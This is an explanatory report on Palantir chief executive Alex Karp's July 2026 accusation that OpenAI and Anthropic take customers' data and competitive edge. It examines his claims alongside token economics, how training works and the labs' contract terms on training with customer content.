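# Alex Karp's July 2026 accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic take customers' data and competitive edge

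## The companies, the technology and the months before the interview

On 1 July 2026 Alex Karp, the chief executive of the American software company Palantir, said on the business channel CNBC that companies paying for the most advanced AI models were getting no value for their money. He said they were also losing their data, know-how and competitive edge to the firms that sell the models. He meant chiefly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. People in the industry call companies that build the most capable AI models frontier labs. Palantir's own products run on the labs' models, but it also competes with the labs for some of the same customers.

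### What the three companies sell

Palantir's software connects an organisation's scattered records so that its staff can act on them. A large manufacturer, for example, may keep its orders, stock levels and machine readings in systems that different vendors built decades apart. Palantir's engineers connect those systems and build a common map of the business, which Palantir calls an ontology, on top of them. *Palantir Technologies Inc*, edgar.tools' summary of the company's filings, lists four main platforms: Gotham, Foundry, Apollo and the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which brings language models into a customer's daily work.

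Palantir's business long centred on governments. Fortune (2026) named the US Army, other branches of the Pentagon and allied militaries among its customers, along with a growing number of companies. Palantir had 954 customers at the end of 2025, according to MarketBeat, and the top twenty had paid an average of $94 million each over twelve months, together roughly two fifths of its revenue. Dina (2026) reported in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* that American companies brought in $984 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $953 million from the US government.

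Palantir does not build its own frontier models. Gioino (2026) wrote that Palantir's core product needs technology from outside AI suppliers to work.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. A business can buy its staff a workplace edition of ChatGPT or Claude, or use an API (application programming interface) to send text from its own software to a model and receive text back. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code have become a large part of the business. OpenAI has also set up a Deployment Company, whose engineers help customers use the models. Palantir popularised that way of working, as Business Insider's *Palantir CEO says AI companies 'don't understand how unlikeable they are'* (2026) pointed out.

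The labs have much more revenue than Palantir. Around the start of June 2026, the technology analyst Evans (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue (the last 28 days multiplied by thirteen) at more than $47 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's at apparently more than $30 billion. These figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts its sales before paying the partners that run its models and OpenAI counts them after. Palantir's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $1.63 billion, a pace of about $6.5 billion a year.

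### One request, from document to answer

Suppose an insurer has a 3,000-word guide to pricing warehouse fire risk, which its underwriters have refined over thirty years of claims. An underwriter asks an AI assistant whether a new application meets the guide. The insurer's software combines the guide, the application and the question into one block of text, called the prompt, and sends it over an encrypted connection to computers that the lab owns or rents.

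There a program cuts the prompt into tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model takes in and produces. A token is about three quarters of a word, by the estimate in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026), so the guide alone makes some 4,000 of them. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

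P(next token | all tokens so far; θ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A frontier model has a vast number of them. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many models first write intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, which the lab often bills for but does not show in full. The answer then goes back to the insurer, and the lab charges for the input and output tokens.

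The weights θ stay the same throughout. The guide shapes the answer only because it is in the prompt. A rival insurer that asks a question a minute later gets its answer from the same weights, which contain nothing from the guide.

Training is the process that does change the weights. Engineers run the model on a large body of text, measure how badly it predicted each token, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

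θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. If a lab put the insurer's guide into the training text, some of its content could end up in the weights, and from there in answers to other customers. The lab would need a stored copy of the prompt and would have to decide separately to train on it, because a lab can store prompts without training on them.

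Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The insurer might supply its guide and ten thousand past decisions, and get back a variant of the model that prices warehouses more the way its own underwriters do. The variant's weights reflect some of the insurer's pricing practice, so it matters who holds them and who else may use them.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the insurer could use one without the guide ever leaving its premises. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so customers have to send text to computers run by the lab or a cloud company. The Philadelphia Inquirer named two open-weight models, Kimi from the Chinese start-up Moonshot and GLM from Zhipu, as nearly matching the top American models at a fraction of the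 price.

The same request can also fall under different legal terms, even when the same model handles it. If an underwriter pastes the guide into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account, the lab's consumer terms apply. The underwriter accepted those terms when signing up, but the insurer never agreed to them. If the request goes through the API or a workplace edition, a commercial contract between the insurer and the lab applies. That contract defines customer content (what the customer sends and what the model returns) and sets out what the lab may do with it.

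### Alpha

The word Karp used for what companies stand to lose, "alpha", comes from investing. It is the part of a return that the market as a whole does not explain. In the usual formula,

α = R − [R_f + β(R_m − R_f)]

R is the return on a fund, R_f the return on a safe asset such as government bills, R_m the return on the whole market, and β a measure of how strongly the fund moves with the market. If a fund with a β of 1.2 earned 12 per cent in a year when bills returned 3 per cent and the market returned 8 per cent, the safe return and the fund's exposure to the market together account for 3 + 1.2 × (8 − 3) = 9 per cent. The remaining 3 percentage points are alpha, which managers tend to attribute to skill.

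Alpha tends to disappear when others learn where it comes from. Once rival funds hear of an underpriced bond, they buy it and the price rises. Karp uses the word more broadly, for whatever lets a firm earn more than its rivals. In that sense the warehouse guide is the insurer's alpha, provided it helps the insurer price fire risk better than its competitors do. Alpha is narrower than confidential data, since a payroll file is confidential but gives a firm no edge. A one-page pricing rule might be worth more than everything else in the archive.

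### The bills of spring 2026

In the months before Karp's accusation, companies' complaints about the labs were mostly about money. During 2025 and early 2026, many employers had pushed their staff to use as much AI as possible, and some treated a person's token use as a sign of productivity. Employers enforced this practice, known as "tokenmaxxing", with leaderboards and in some cases with penalties for leaving an allotted token budget unused, according to IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?*, which places the peak in spring 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "if your $500K engineer isn't burning $250K in tokens, something is wrong." Gergely, in *The Pulse*, described developers who ran AI agents only to climb the internal rankings.

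Average monthly spending on tokens rose thirteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026 among the businesses covered by Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that token prices had fallen over much of this time, so the number of tokens presumably grew even faster than spending. By June, the labs were raising prices across the board, according to TechCentral.ie's *Companies balk at soaring AI bills* (2026), which quoted a start-up investor's phrase for the years of cheap access, "subsidised intelligence".

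Much of the growth in volume came from agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps without waiting for a person. SmarterX attributed this growth to agents querying the model again and again. At each step, the agent normally sends the model the whole record of the task so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a twenty-step task makes the model process 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 tokens, or 210,000 in all, although the final record is only 20,000 tokens long. Labs charge less for text they have processed recently, which lowers the bill, but the bill still grows faster than the number of steps.

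Uber became the standard example of AI overspending. According to Ramp, it used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rising spending on Claude with anything customers would value. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Palantir CEO has a blunt verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Uber then capped employees' spending on coding agents at $1,500 a month. In TechCrunch's *The token bill comes due*, the head of the FinOps Foundation, which focuses on cloud computing costs, said some companies had spent three times their annual token budget by April. In a KPMG survey cited by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), 26 per cent of companies had a comprehensive view of their AI costs, while 22 per cent had none or learned the figure from the bill.

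It is less clear than the headlines suggested how widespread the trouble was. Most of the coverage repeats the same few names (Uber, Meta, Microsoft), and some of the sources make money from controlling costs. Ramp, for example, sells software for managing company spending. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) talked to more than 50 corporate customers for *TokenBudgeting* and thought the Uber and Meta stories were overstated. They attributed those cases to poor incentives that they did not find elsewhere, but they did find that token budgets had become normal. The safer conclusion seems to be that by June most large customers were monitoring their token costs, and a smaller number had been badly surprised by them.

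### Karp in June

Karp took up the subject on 4 June at AIPCon 10, Palantir's customer conference, in an interview with TBPN, a talk show that OpenAI owns. He compared tokenmaxxing to a porn addiction. He said language models were "magical" at producing code that is almost right, but could not replace a company's own knowledge of how to drill for oil or underwrite a risk. According to Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Says Tokkenmaxxing Is Like Having a Porn Addiction*, he called the frontier labs "super charismatic" with investors and "super not charismatic with enterprises". He also said, in *Alex Karp LIVE from AIPCon 10* (2026), that he tells prospective customers to spend two days with a frontier lab first, then lets them in when they come back clamouring.

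Six days later Karp spoke to CNBC's Sara Eisen. Anthropic had filed to go public on 1 June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Palantir's shares had fallen by more than a quarter since January, according to Miami Herald's *Palantir CEO takes pointed shot at Anthropic*. Eisen asked whether the labs could replicate what Palantir does, a question that was troubling investors. Karp answered that nobody in the companies he dealt with was worried about it. "In private, every single enterprise we deal with is unhappy," he said of the labs' customers, in the transcript published as *Alex Karp* (2026). He said people came away from the labs "screaming" because the labs did not understand their business and only wanted to sell them more tokens. He called the labs' attempt to copy Palantir with a deployment company "a complete farce".

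Karp backed his insults with an argument about error. He said a language model works by probability, which suits an investor, who can do well by being right 51 per cent of the time, but not a carmaker that needs a particular part. He concluded that for the next seven years or so the value would lie in implementation, the work of fitting a model into an organisation, which is what Palantir sells. He still called the models crucial and spoke warmly of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic.

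Karp named no unhappy customer and gave no figures. If Palantir sends prospects to the labs first, he hears mainly from the dissatisfied ones, because those who like what they find have little reason to return. Anthropic's revenue had grown about fivefold in five months, which is hard to reconcile with universal discontent, although a company can spend heavily on a product and still resent it.

Karp did not accuse the labs of taking anything from their customers in either interview. He came closest on 4 June, when he said that a business should keep its specialised knowledge on its own premises, much as an intelligence service keeps classified data out of a public cloud. Others were already worrying about data that month. Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models on 9 June, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in an essay that customers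 were paying for AI twice, once in money and once in proprietary data. Karp returned to CNBC on 1 July, the week Palantir announced an expanded partnership with Nvidia, and combined the worry about data with the complaint about cost.

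## What Karp alleged, claim by claim

CNBC had invited Karp onto its morning programme, *Squawk Box*, to talk about Palantir's partnership with Nvidia. The two companies were offering what they called sovereign AI infrastructure to the US government and critical industries, as Kahn explained in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The offering combines Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models with Palantir's AIP. Karp promised to be "more adult" than usual, and within a minute he said his clients had lost trust in the frontier labs.

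The interview ran for 20-odd minutes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview* (2026). An automatic transcript, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026), covers about the first seven and a half minutes and contains mistakes. For example, it has Karp accusing the labs of stealing "the weights in alpha", while Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* (2026) has "weights and alpha", which makes more sense.

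Karp first said that a language model becomes useful in a factory or on a battlefield only with an "application layer" around it. Palantir's version is its ontology, which he said stops the model from "caching your data and replicating your business". He then turned to how the labs had sold their models. He mentioned "Sam and Dario" and said he wasn't "throwing shade at them", but that "something has gone completely wrong." He said American companies expected to waste their time with tokens, get no value and lose their intellectual property (IP) to the labs. When the interviewer said that this did sound like shade, Karp replied, "This is reporting."

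In the transcribed part, Karp never said "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", which explains how one analyst could write that he had not named the labs. But he did mention Sam and Dario, and few viewers can have doubted that he meant Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

### Six claims

Karp moved quickly between his own opinions, his customers' complaints and questions he left unanswered. His accusation contains six claims, which he expressed in quite different ways.

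| Claim | Karp's words | How he put it |
|---|---|---|
| Labs store customers' data | "Where is it cached?" "Are you keeping the data?" | As questions, though his praise of the ontology implied that the answer is yes |
| Labs use the data to rebuild customers' businesses | "Are you going to enter our business?" | As a question, with the same implication |
| Labs steal customers' weights and alpha | "stealing the weights and alpha of my business" | In the voice of an angry customer |
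| Tokens create no value | "paying for tokens that create no value" | In the voice of an angry customer |
| Customers are furious but silent in public | "these people are livid" | As fact, from his own conversations |
| Silicon Valley would control military models | "do they get to control the weights" | As a question, which he answered himself |

Karp's evidence for these claims was what customers had told him in private. He named no customer and cited no document, contract clause or incident, and the press accounts of the whole interview don't mention any either.

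What Karp's sources tell him carries some weight, because Palantir had 653 American commercial customers by the middle of 2026 and he talks to many of the people who run them. But it is evidence of what those people believe. An executive who fears that a lab is copying the company's methods usually can't see what the lab trains its models on. The executive can report a large bill and a disappointing result, so Karp's sources support "no value" better than "stealing".

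Press reports did not always distinguish Karp's own claims from those he attributed to customers. The Wall Street Journal column *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* (2026) put the line about worthless tokens inside a second set of quotation marks, as something customers say. Tom's Hardware treated the line as Karp's own charge and wrote in its headline that he claimed the labs steal customers' data. The transcript instead refers to stolen weights and alpha. The words "my business" suggest that he was still speaking as a customer at that point. He had described the whole performance as reporting, but he plainly agreed with it.

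Karp's questions about data can be read as a milder claim that the labs owe their customers clear answers, which is hard to dispute. He conceded that a company could work safely even with a closed frontier model, provided the lab answered "a very basic question" about whether it keeps the data and plans to enter the customer's business. Later in the interview, according to Tom's Hardware, he called Silicon Valley's habit of saying "you can trust me because I never lied" "B.S." He also worried about services that pass data to third parties, which may not have made the same promises.

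Karp also used the word "cached" without distinguishing between two kinds of storage. The lab or its cloud supplier may keep a copy of a prompt for minutes, to make a repeated request cheaper, or for weeks, so that staff can investigate misuse. In both cases the copy sits on their computers, outside the model.

Karp said many executives don't want to complain in public and leave it to him, the "crazy person". Large companies do often avoid criticising a supplier they depend on, but his claim is hard to test, because if nobody complains openly, an outsider can't tell a frightened customer from a contented one. Karp's "every single enterprise" is surely too strong, whatever the people who talk to Palantir feel.

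On the military, Karp asked who would control the weights when the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, orders an application from a lab. He said that handing the battlefield to "the consensus view in Silicon Valley" would be "effing insane". This worry is more about power than theft, because whoever holds a model's weights can change the model, refuse a use or switch it off. An analyst from the investment bank DA Davidson gave the worry some support on Palantir's August earnings call, saying that frontier models had disappeared from the market a couple of times during the year after a decision by either the government or the company. But if the government made the decision, Silicon Valley was not in charge, even though the lab held the weights.

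Karp also talked of a "wealth tax", which SiliconANGLE took to mean the high price of tokens. That is probably a misreading. Karp said the tax would start with the billionaires and that everyone at the studio table would pay it, which sounds like an actual tax. CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Alexander Karp* quotes him warning that a revolution that made him 50 times wealthier and everyone else 10 per cent wealthier would "drive political insanity". He seems to have been predicting that voters would punish the rich because the labs had oversold AI. If so, the remark is separate from his six charges about what the labs do to their customers.

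### What "stealing the weights" could mean

Most of the labs' customers don't have their own models, so they have no weights, and it isn't obvious what a lab could steal from them.

Taken literally, the charge can apply only to a customer that has fine-tuned a model. Suppose the insurer with the warehouse guide pays a lab to do this. If the lab's own weights are θ, the insurer's variant has the weights

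θ(insurer) = θ + Δ

where Δ is everything that the guide and the ten thousand past decisions changed. A lab that fine-tunes one of its closed models normally keeps the variant on its own or a cloud company's computers, so it holds Δ from the start. Theft would then mean using Δ in a way the insurer had not agreed to, for example by building it into a product for other insurers. Karp described no such case.

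Palantir had used the word "weights" more broadly the day before, in a nine-point post on "AI sovereignty". According to 赵, in *狂喷大模型巨头*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the post described weights as the distilled form of what an institution has learned through hard experience. It warned that an institution that lets others control its weights lets them take its alpha. In this sense, the insurer's weights are any weights that its know-how has shaped, so a lab that trained its own general model on the insurer's prompts would be taking the insurer's weights.

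This is probably what Karp meant. It fits another question he asked that morning, "Why wouldn't I control the weights?", and the open-weight models he was there to promote. He said customers want "control over their compute, their models, their data stack and their alpha", in a passage SiliconANGLE (2026) also quoted. But this reading makes the charge a claim about training. If a lab does not train on what its commercial customers send, their know-how never reaches its weights. Staff who read the prompts could still learn the pricing rule, but that would be a different offence.

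Tom's Hardware read the phrase even more loosely, as covering customers' data, the connections within it and their business processes. Under that reading, "weights" means almost nothing beyond what "alpha" already covers.

### The billion-dollar question

Karp made one argument of his own, about prices, and otherwise reported what others had told him. He said that a seller who could make a customer $1 billion tomorrow would offer to do it for 30 per cent. "Why are they charging for tokens if it's so valuable?" he asked. He wanted viewers to conclude that the labs don't believe in the value of their own product.

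The gap he pointed to can be enormous. Suppose a project earns a company $1 billion and uses one billion tokens, at an invented but plausible price of $10 per million. The two ways of charging give

share of the value: 0.30 × $1,000,000,000 = $300,000,000

price per token: 1,000 × $10 = $10,000

The lab collects one thirty-thousandth of what Karp's seller would ask for. Uncertainty about whether a project will succeed can't fully explain the gap. If only one such project in a thousand succeeded and the rest earned nothing, a 30 per cent share would still bring in an average of $300,000 per project, thirty times the token bill.

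Competition explains it much better. Suppose the computing for the project costs the lab $4,000. If the lab asks for $300 million, a rival with a similar model can offer the same work for $200 million and still make a large profit. A third can ask for $50 million. The bidding stops somewhere near the cost of the computing, and the customer keeps nearly all of the billion. The price then depends on the cost of supplying the tokens and how many others can supply them, and it indicates very little about what the tokens are worth to the buyer. Kahn compared this to electricity, which a utility sells by the unit, whatever the customer does with it. Microsoft likewise doesn't ask for a percentage of a deal won with a PowerPoint presentation.

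It would also be hard to measure how much of a customer's profit came from the model. If the insurer's profit on warehouses rises by $20 million after it starts using a model, the gain may come partly from the model, partly from its underwriters and partly from a year with few fires. A lab that charged a share of the profit would have to agree on the split with the insurer and inspect its accounts. Most uses are also tiny. A company whose 1,000 employees each send 50 requests a day makes 50,000 requests daily, many of them to tidy up an email, and nobody could negotiate a percentage of each. Charging by the token works for all of them. This is why sellers of general-purpose inputs, such as electricity, cloud computing and steel, tend to charge by quantity, while payment by results is more common for a specific job with a visible outcome, such as winning a lawsuit.

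Kahn also noticed that the argument works against Karp's other complaint. A lab paid by results would have to take over whole tasks and learn how the customer makes its money, so a company worried about losing its alpha should prefer to buy tokens.

Still, Karp's point about incentives has some merit. An agent might finish a job with 100,000 tokens, or take unnecessary steps and use a million. At $10 per million tokens, the lab earns $1 in the first case and $10 in the second, and the customer pays the extra $9. Competition limits this only if customers can tell an efficient model from a wasteful one, and many companies barely knew what they were spending. Karp's test is also fairer when a lab sends in engineers to deliver a particular result. If the lab won't make any of its fee depend on that result, a customer might reasonably ask why.

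Palantir presents its own pricing as the alternative. "We do not get paid for clicks or tokens or chats," Karp told shareholders in August, as Channel Dive reported. Kahn wrote that Palantir charges a percentage of the value it creates. From outside, the deals Palantir listed that month look more conventional. A non-profit health system that had begun with a pilot agreed to $37 million over three years, and a software company agreed to $15 million over five months. A customer that signs after a successful pilot pays after seeing some value, but a sum announced at signing is not obviously 30 per cent of the value created.

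### Whether tokens create value

Outsiders can check the "no value" claim most easily. It is wrong if taken literally, but the evidence for a weaker version is quite good.

Software is the natural place to look because coding tools make up so much of the labs' business. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as it used to. Much of the extra work evidently is held up before release or goes into code that nobody needed.

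Whether the remaining 30 per cent is worth paying for depends on the bill. Take ten engineers who cost $500,000 a year each, and assume, generously, that 30 per cent more releases are worth 30 per cent of their combined cost:

| Token spending per engineer | Token bill for ten | Value of extra releases | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 a month (Uber's cap) | $180,000 a year | $1,500,000 | +$1,320,000 |
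| $250,000 a year (Huang's benchmark) | $2,500,000 a year | $1,500,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The same technology can therefore be worth its price at one firm but not at another. The estimated gain depends heavily on the value assumed for the extra releases. If hardly anyone downloads them, the gain could shrink to almost nothing, and Karp would be close to right about that team.

There is less evidence from outside software. Kahn accepted that many large companies were worried about their returns from AI, which he thought contradicted Karp's description of them as "chillaxing". But he wrote that some were reporting real value, particularly in software development and customer service. He thought the companies that weren't seeing value had often picked unimportant uses or had not reorganised their work around the technology.

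Palantir's own executives don't really believe that tokens are worthless. In August, Karp said that only Palantir had shown it could turn tokens into real economic gains (Axios, 2026). Many of those tokens come from the labs' models, so the models' output must have some value to extract. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, was more moderate on the August earnings call, saying that the market had created "far more intelligence than it has converted into value", which roughly matches the software figures.

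Sankar also offered the closest thing to a test, according to a transcript of the call, StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). He said that a large Silicon Valley technology company, which he did not name, had a frontier lab's deployment team compete against Palantir's engineers. By his account, the lab chose to automate the handling of support tickets and delivered nothing of value, while Palantir built agents that recommended changes to marketing, packaging and pricing, and won a contract worth $10 million a year. Sankar said that the customer, the timeline and the models were the same, and that Palantir's software and engineers were the only difference. But the two teams worked on different problems, and Palantir's may have been the more valuable one to solve. The anecdote is some evidence that good implementation matters, but since Palantir succeeded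 with the same models, it hardly shows that they are useless.

The two halves of Karp's accusation are also in tension. He described models that are no use to the companies paying for them, yet capable enough to rebuild those companies' businesses. Both could be true if the labs learn from customers now and profit from that knowledge later, with better models. Karp hinted at this when he said the "true cost" of AI includes what a company loses, "meaning the value of your business". But he did not estimate that loss for any company.

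### The later versions

Karp repeated the accusation on Palantir's earnings call on Monday 3 August, a date confirmed by Fore (2026) in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars*. This time he asked fewer questions. He said companies were paying for the right to have the labs move their IP, know-how and expertise into a model, so that the labs could build a competing business. He said the labs' leaders did this for what they took to be moral reasons, because they thought themselves superior: "They deserve to colonize your enterprise. You deserve to be colonized." Evans (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Declares War on AI Labs* on the Cloud Wars site, and Barchart both quote the passage this way.

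In July Karp mostly asked whether the labs would enter their customers' businesses, but in August he said that this was the purpose, without citing anything that had come to light in between. The only customer that Palantir's executives quoted at length on the call was the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, which praised Palantir. Nobody named a company that a lab had harmed.

Karp offered Palantir's results as a reason to believe him, especially the 149 per cent growth in its American commercial revenue. Those results show that companies want what Palantir sells, and some may well be buying it out of fear of the labs, but they can't show that the fear is justified. If growth could prove such claims, Anthropic's fivefold growth in five months would prove that tokens are valuable.

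By October Karp had a new explanation for the price of tokens. He said that the labs discount them to "get access to your IP so that their models get better", not to enlarge the market, according to the profile *Alexander Karp*. In the same profile, he claimed that closed models may be "exfiltrating" companies' data, meaning copying it out of their systems without permission.

The new explanation sits oddly beside the July complaint, in which customers were paying too much. For both to hold, a token has to be worth less to the customer than its price, while the price is less than the token costs to produce:

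value to customer < price < cost to lab

By Karp's account, the customer and the lab both lose on every sale, so only the data could make the trade worthwhile for the lab. That is possible, but start-ups have sold below cost for decades to win customers before their rivals do. Karp ruled out this more ordinary explanation without giving a reason.

The most specific version of the charge came from Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer and chief legal officer. On the August call, he said that companies using the labs without Palantir were paying to give away their most important secrets, which "become the training data embedded in the foundations of all future models". Taylor asserted this himself rather than posing it as a question or attributing it to a customer. For the claim to be true, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to train on what their commercial customers send them, and the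 contracts those customers sign include terms on such training.

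## What the contracts say about training on customers' data

Taylor's claim contradicts the contracts, in which OpenAI and Anthropic both promise commercial customers not to train on the data they send unless the customer agrees. But the promises have gaps, and customers have few ways to check whether a lab keeps them.

OpenAI's business customers accept its Services Agreement, which covers the API and workplace editions such as ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business. The current version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online contracts. The May 2025 version has an identical clause on training. ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* to 17 June 2025.

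Each lab adds further terms for particular products, which override the main contract where the two conflict. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) date from 13 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* were online in the same month. Each lab also has a data processing addendum, and OpenAI's (OpenAI, 2025) covers only personal data. Large customers can negotiate these standard terms, and an order form signed with OpenAI takes precedence over everything else, so some companies may have stronger protection than the published terms give.

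### Ownership and the bar on training

Customers keep their rights to what they send and own the answers they receive. Under clause 4.1 of the OpenAI agreement, the customer "retains all ownership rights in Input" and "owns all Output", and OpenAI transfers any rights it may have in the answers to the customer. Section B of Anthropic's terms is similar, but Anthropic transfers its rights in the answers only if the customer complies with the terms.

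Ownership protects a customer less than it seems to. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the consumer terms, OpenAI grants the same ownership to people with personal accounts but reserves the right to use their chats to improve its services. OpenAI also warns in clause 4.4 that owning an answer doesn't stop a rival from getting a similar one. An insurer that wants to protect its guide to warehouse fires has to rely on the clauses about how its data may be used.

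OpenAI's terms allow it to use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve ..." unless the customer explicitly agrees. ConductAtlas' *No Use of Customer Content for Training* records that this wording was in force in July 2026, the month of Karp's interview. The list of permitted purposes is probably the stronger protection, because it also rules out uses that don't involve training a model, such as building a rival insurance product from an insurer's prompts.

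Under Anthropic's blunter ban, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". The ban alone wouldn't stop its staff from reading the insurer's guide and copying the pricing rule by hand, but the confidentiality clause does. Under that clause, customer content is the customer's confidential information, and Anthropic may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its duties under the contract. OpenAI's confidentiality clause works the same way.

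Both confidentiality clauses exempt whatever a lab develops independently. If a lab started selling a pricing tool that resembled the insurer's guide, it could say that its engineers had worked out the rule from public claims data. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) required a company relying on this exemption to demonstrate that it applied. Anthropic has since dropped that requirement, which may weaken a suspicious customer's position.

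Anthropic has also widened its ban, which in 2024 covered only "paid Services", by dropping the word "paid". OpenAI has loosened its ban. In an older contract, its *Business Terms*, the ban had no exception for customers who agree, and preventing abuse was not among the permitted purposes. Adding that purpose makes it unclear whether OpenAI may train a misuse detector on customers' prompts, which it could call preventing abuse but which would also improve the service.

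Dinneen and Vagle (2026) argued in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that the labs have strong incentives to alter or circumvent their commitment as their market power grows. Either lab can amend its standard terms with 30 days' notice. But Anthropic's changes do not apply retroactively, so it could not use a change made in 2027 to justify training on a forecast that a customer sent in 2026. OpenAI's changes generally don't affect order forms that both sides have already signed.

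### How a customer can lift the ban

A customer of OpenAI's API can lift the ban by changing a setting. OpenAI's help page *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* says that the owner of an organisation's account can share feedback, test and fine-tuning data, or ordinary prompts and answers. All sharing is off by default. If the owner turns on feedback sharing, anyone in the organisation can press a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a page for trying out models, and choose to send OpenAI the conversation so far, including uploaded files. Enterprise customers can't share their ordinary prompts and answers, and customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI doesn't store after processing, can't share anything.

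OpenAI pays for some of this data in tokens. Eligible organisations get up to 1 million free tokens a day on its larger models and up to 10 million on its smaller ones. At an assumed price of $10 per million, the allowance for the larger models is worth

1 × $10 × 365 = $3,650 a year

This programme is the closest match in the published terms to Karp's October claim that the labs discount tokens to get customers' IP. But the customer has to switch it on, and OpenAI tells participants not to share confidential or proprietary information. A bank is unlikely to sell its competitive edge for $3,650, though a start-up might find the offer attractive.

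Anthropic has a Development Partner Program, which a customer also joins by turning on a setting. Anthropic may then use the customer's data "in connection with Anthropic's products and services, including to train models". This permission covers more than training, so whoever controls the setting can grant Anthropic broad use of the customer's data.

Some other ways around the ban are less obvious. Both labs may use customers' feedback freely, and neither explains in its main contract what happens when a complaint quotes confidential text. A bug report that contains the insurer's guide is arguably both feedback and customer content. ConductAtlas points out that OpenAI doesn't specify how a customer "explicitly agrees" to training, and advises companies to check which product settings or supplementary terms might count as agreement.

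Under OpenAI's terms for custom versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, a builder who shares a GPT with others grants OpenAI an irrevocable licence to use, copy, modify and distribute it, including any documents uploaded to it. The clause does not mention training. OpenAI presumably wrote it for public GPTs, but the wording does not exclude one that an employee shares only with colleagues.

Karp's worry about services that pass data to third parties also has some basis. If a user connects an outside app to ChatGPT, OpenAI may send the app relevant parts of the user's content. The app's terms then apply, and OpenAI takes no responsibility for what happens to the data.

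### Usage records and fine-tuned models

The ban on training covers customer content, but not the records a lab keeps about how customers use its service. In its developer documentation, OpenAI calls these records "system data" and defines them as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content. Examples include usage statistics, billing information and support requests. The confidentiality clause may protect some of these records.

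The most revealing item on OpenAI's list is the "structured output schema", a template that the customer's software gives the model so that every answer has the same fields. A template for pricing warehouse insurance might have fields for the age of the sprinklers, the roofing material and the distance to the nearest fire station. Anyone who read it would learn which factors the insurer considers, but not how much weight it gives each one.

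Neither lab's main contract gives it a general right to compile aggregated statistics from customers' content. Anthropic's does not define usage data. In earlier terms for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) defined usage data as excluding content and gave the volume of use as an example. It is unclear how either lab would classify a figure calculated from customers' prompts, such as the share of banks' requests that are about mortgages.

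Fine-tuning is the one case in which a lab trains on a commercial customer's data as part of the service. Anthropic treats the files a customer supplies for fine-tuning as customer content and permits the training "solely for Customer's use". Anthropic may therefore run the insurer's variant, with the weights θ + Δ, only for the insurer. If Anthropic built Δ, the insurer's part of those weights, into a product for others, it would literally be "stealing the weights" and would clearly breach the contract.

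The insurer controls how the lab uses Δ, but it cannot take Δ with it. Anthropic never promises to hand over a fine-tuned model's weights. OpenAI's 2025 agreement does not settle who owns such a model. A lawyer could argue that the model is "output from the Services based on the Input" and so belongs to the customer, but OpenAI can hardly have meant to give away a model that consists almost entirely of its own weights. The agreement's restrictions on the fine-tuning files still apply, because those files are customer content too.

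### The clauses against competing models

OpenAI's 2025 agreement also restricts customers, who may not use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. The exceptions are models that mainly sort or classify data and that the customer does not distribute, and fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's restriction is broader, forbidding customers to use its services to build any "competing product or service" or to train competing models.

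The labs want to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. But the clauses can also affect a customer that doesn't want to become an AI company. Suppose the insurer saves 50,000 answers about warehouses, all of which it owns, and trains an open-weight model on them. OpenAI's exception covers the new model if it only sorts applications into risk classes for the insurer's own use. But if it is a general assistant that replaces ChatGPT for the underwriters, OpenAI could call it a competitor. A company that follows Karp's advice to control its own weights therefore can't assume it is allowed to train them on a lab's answers.

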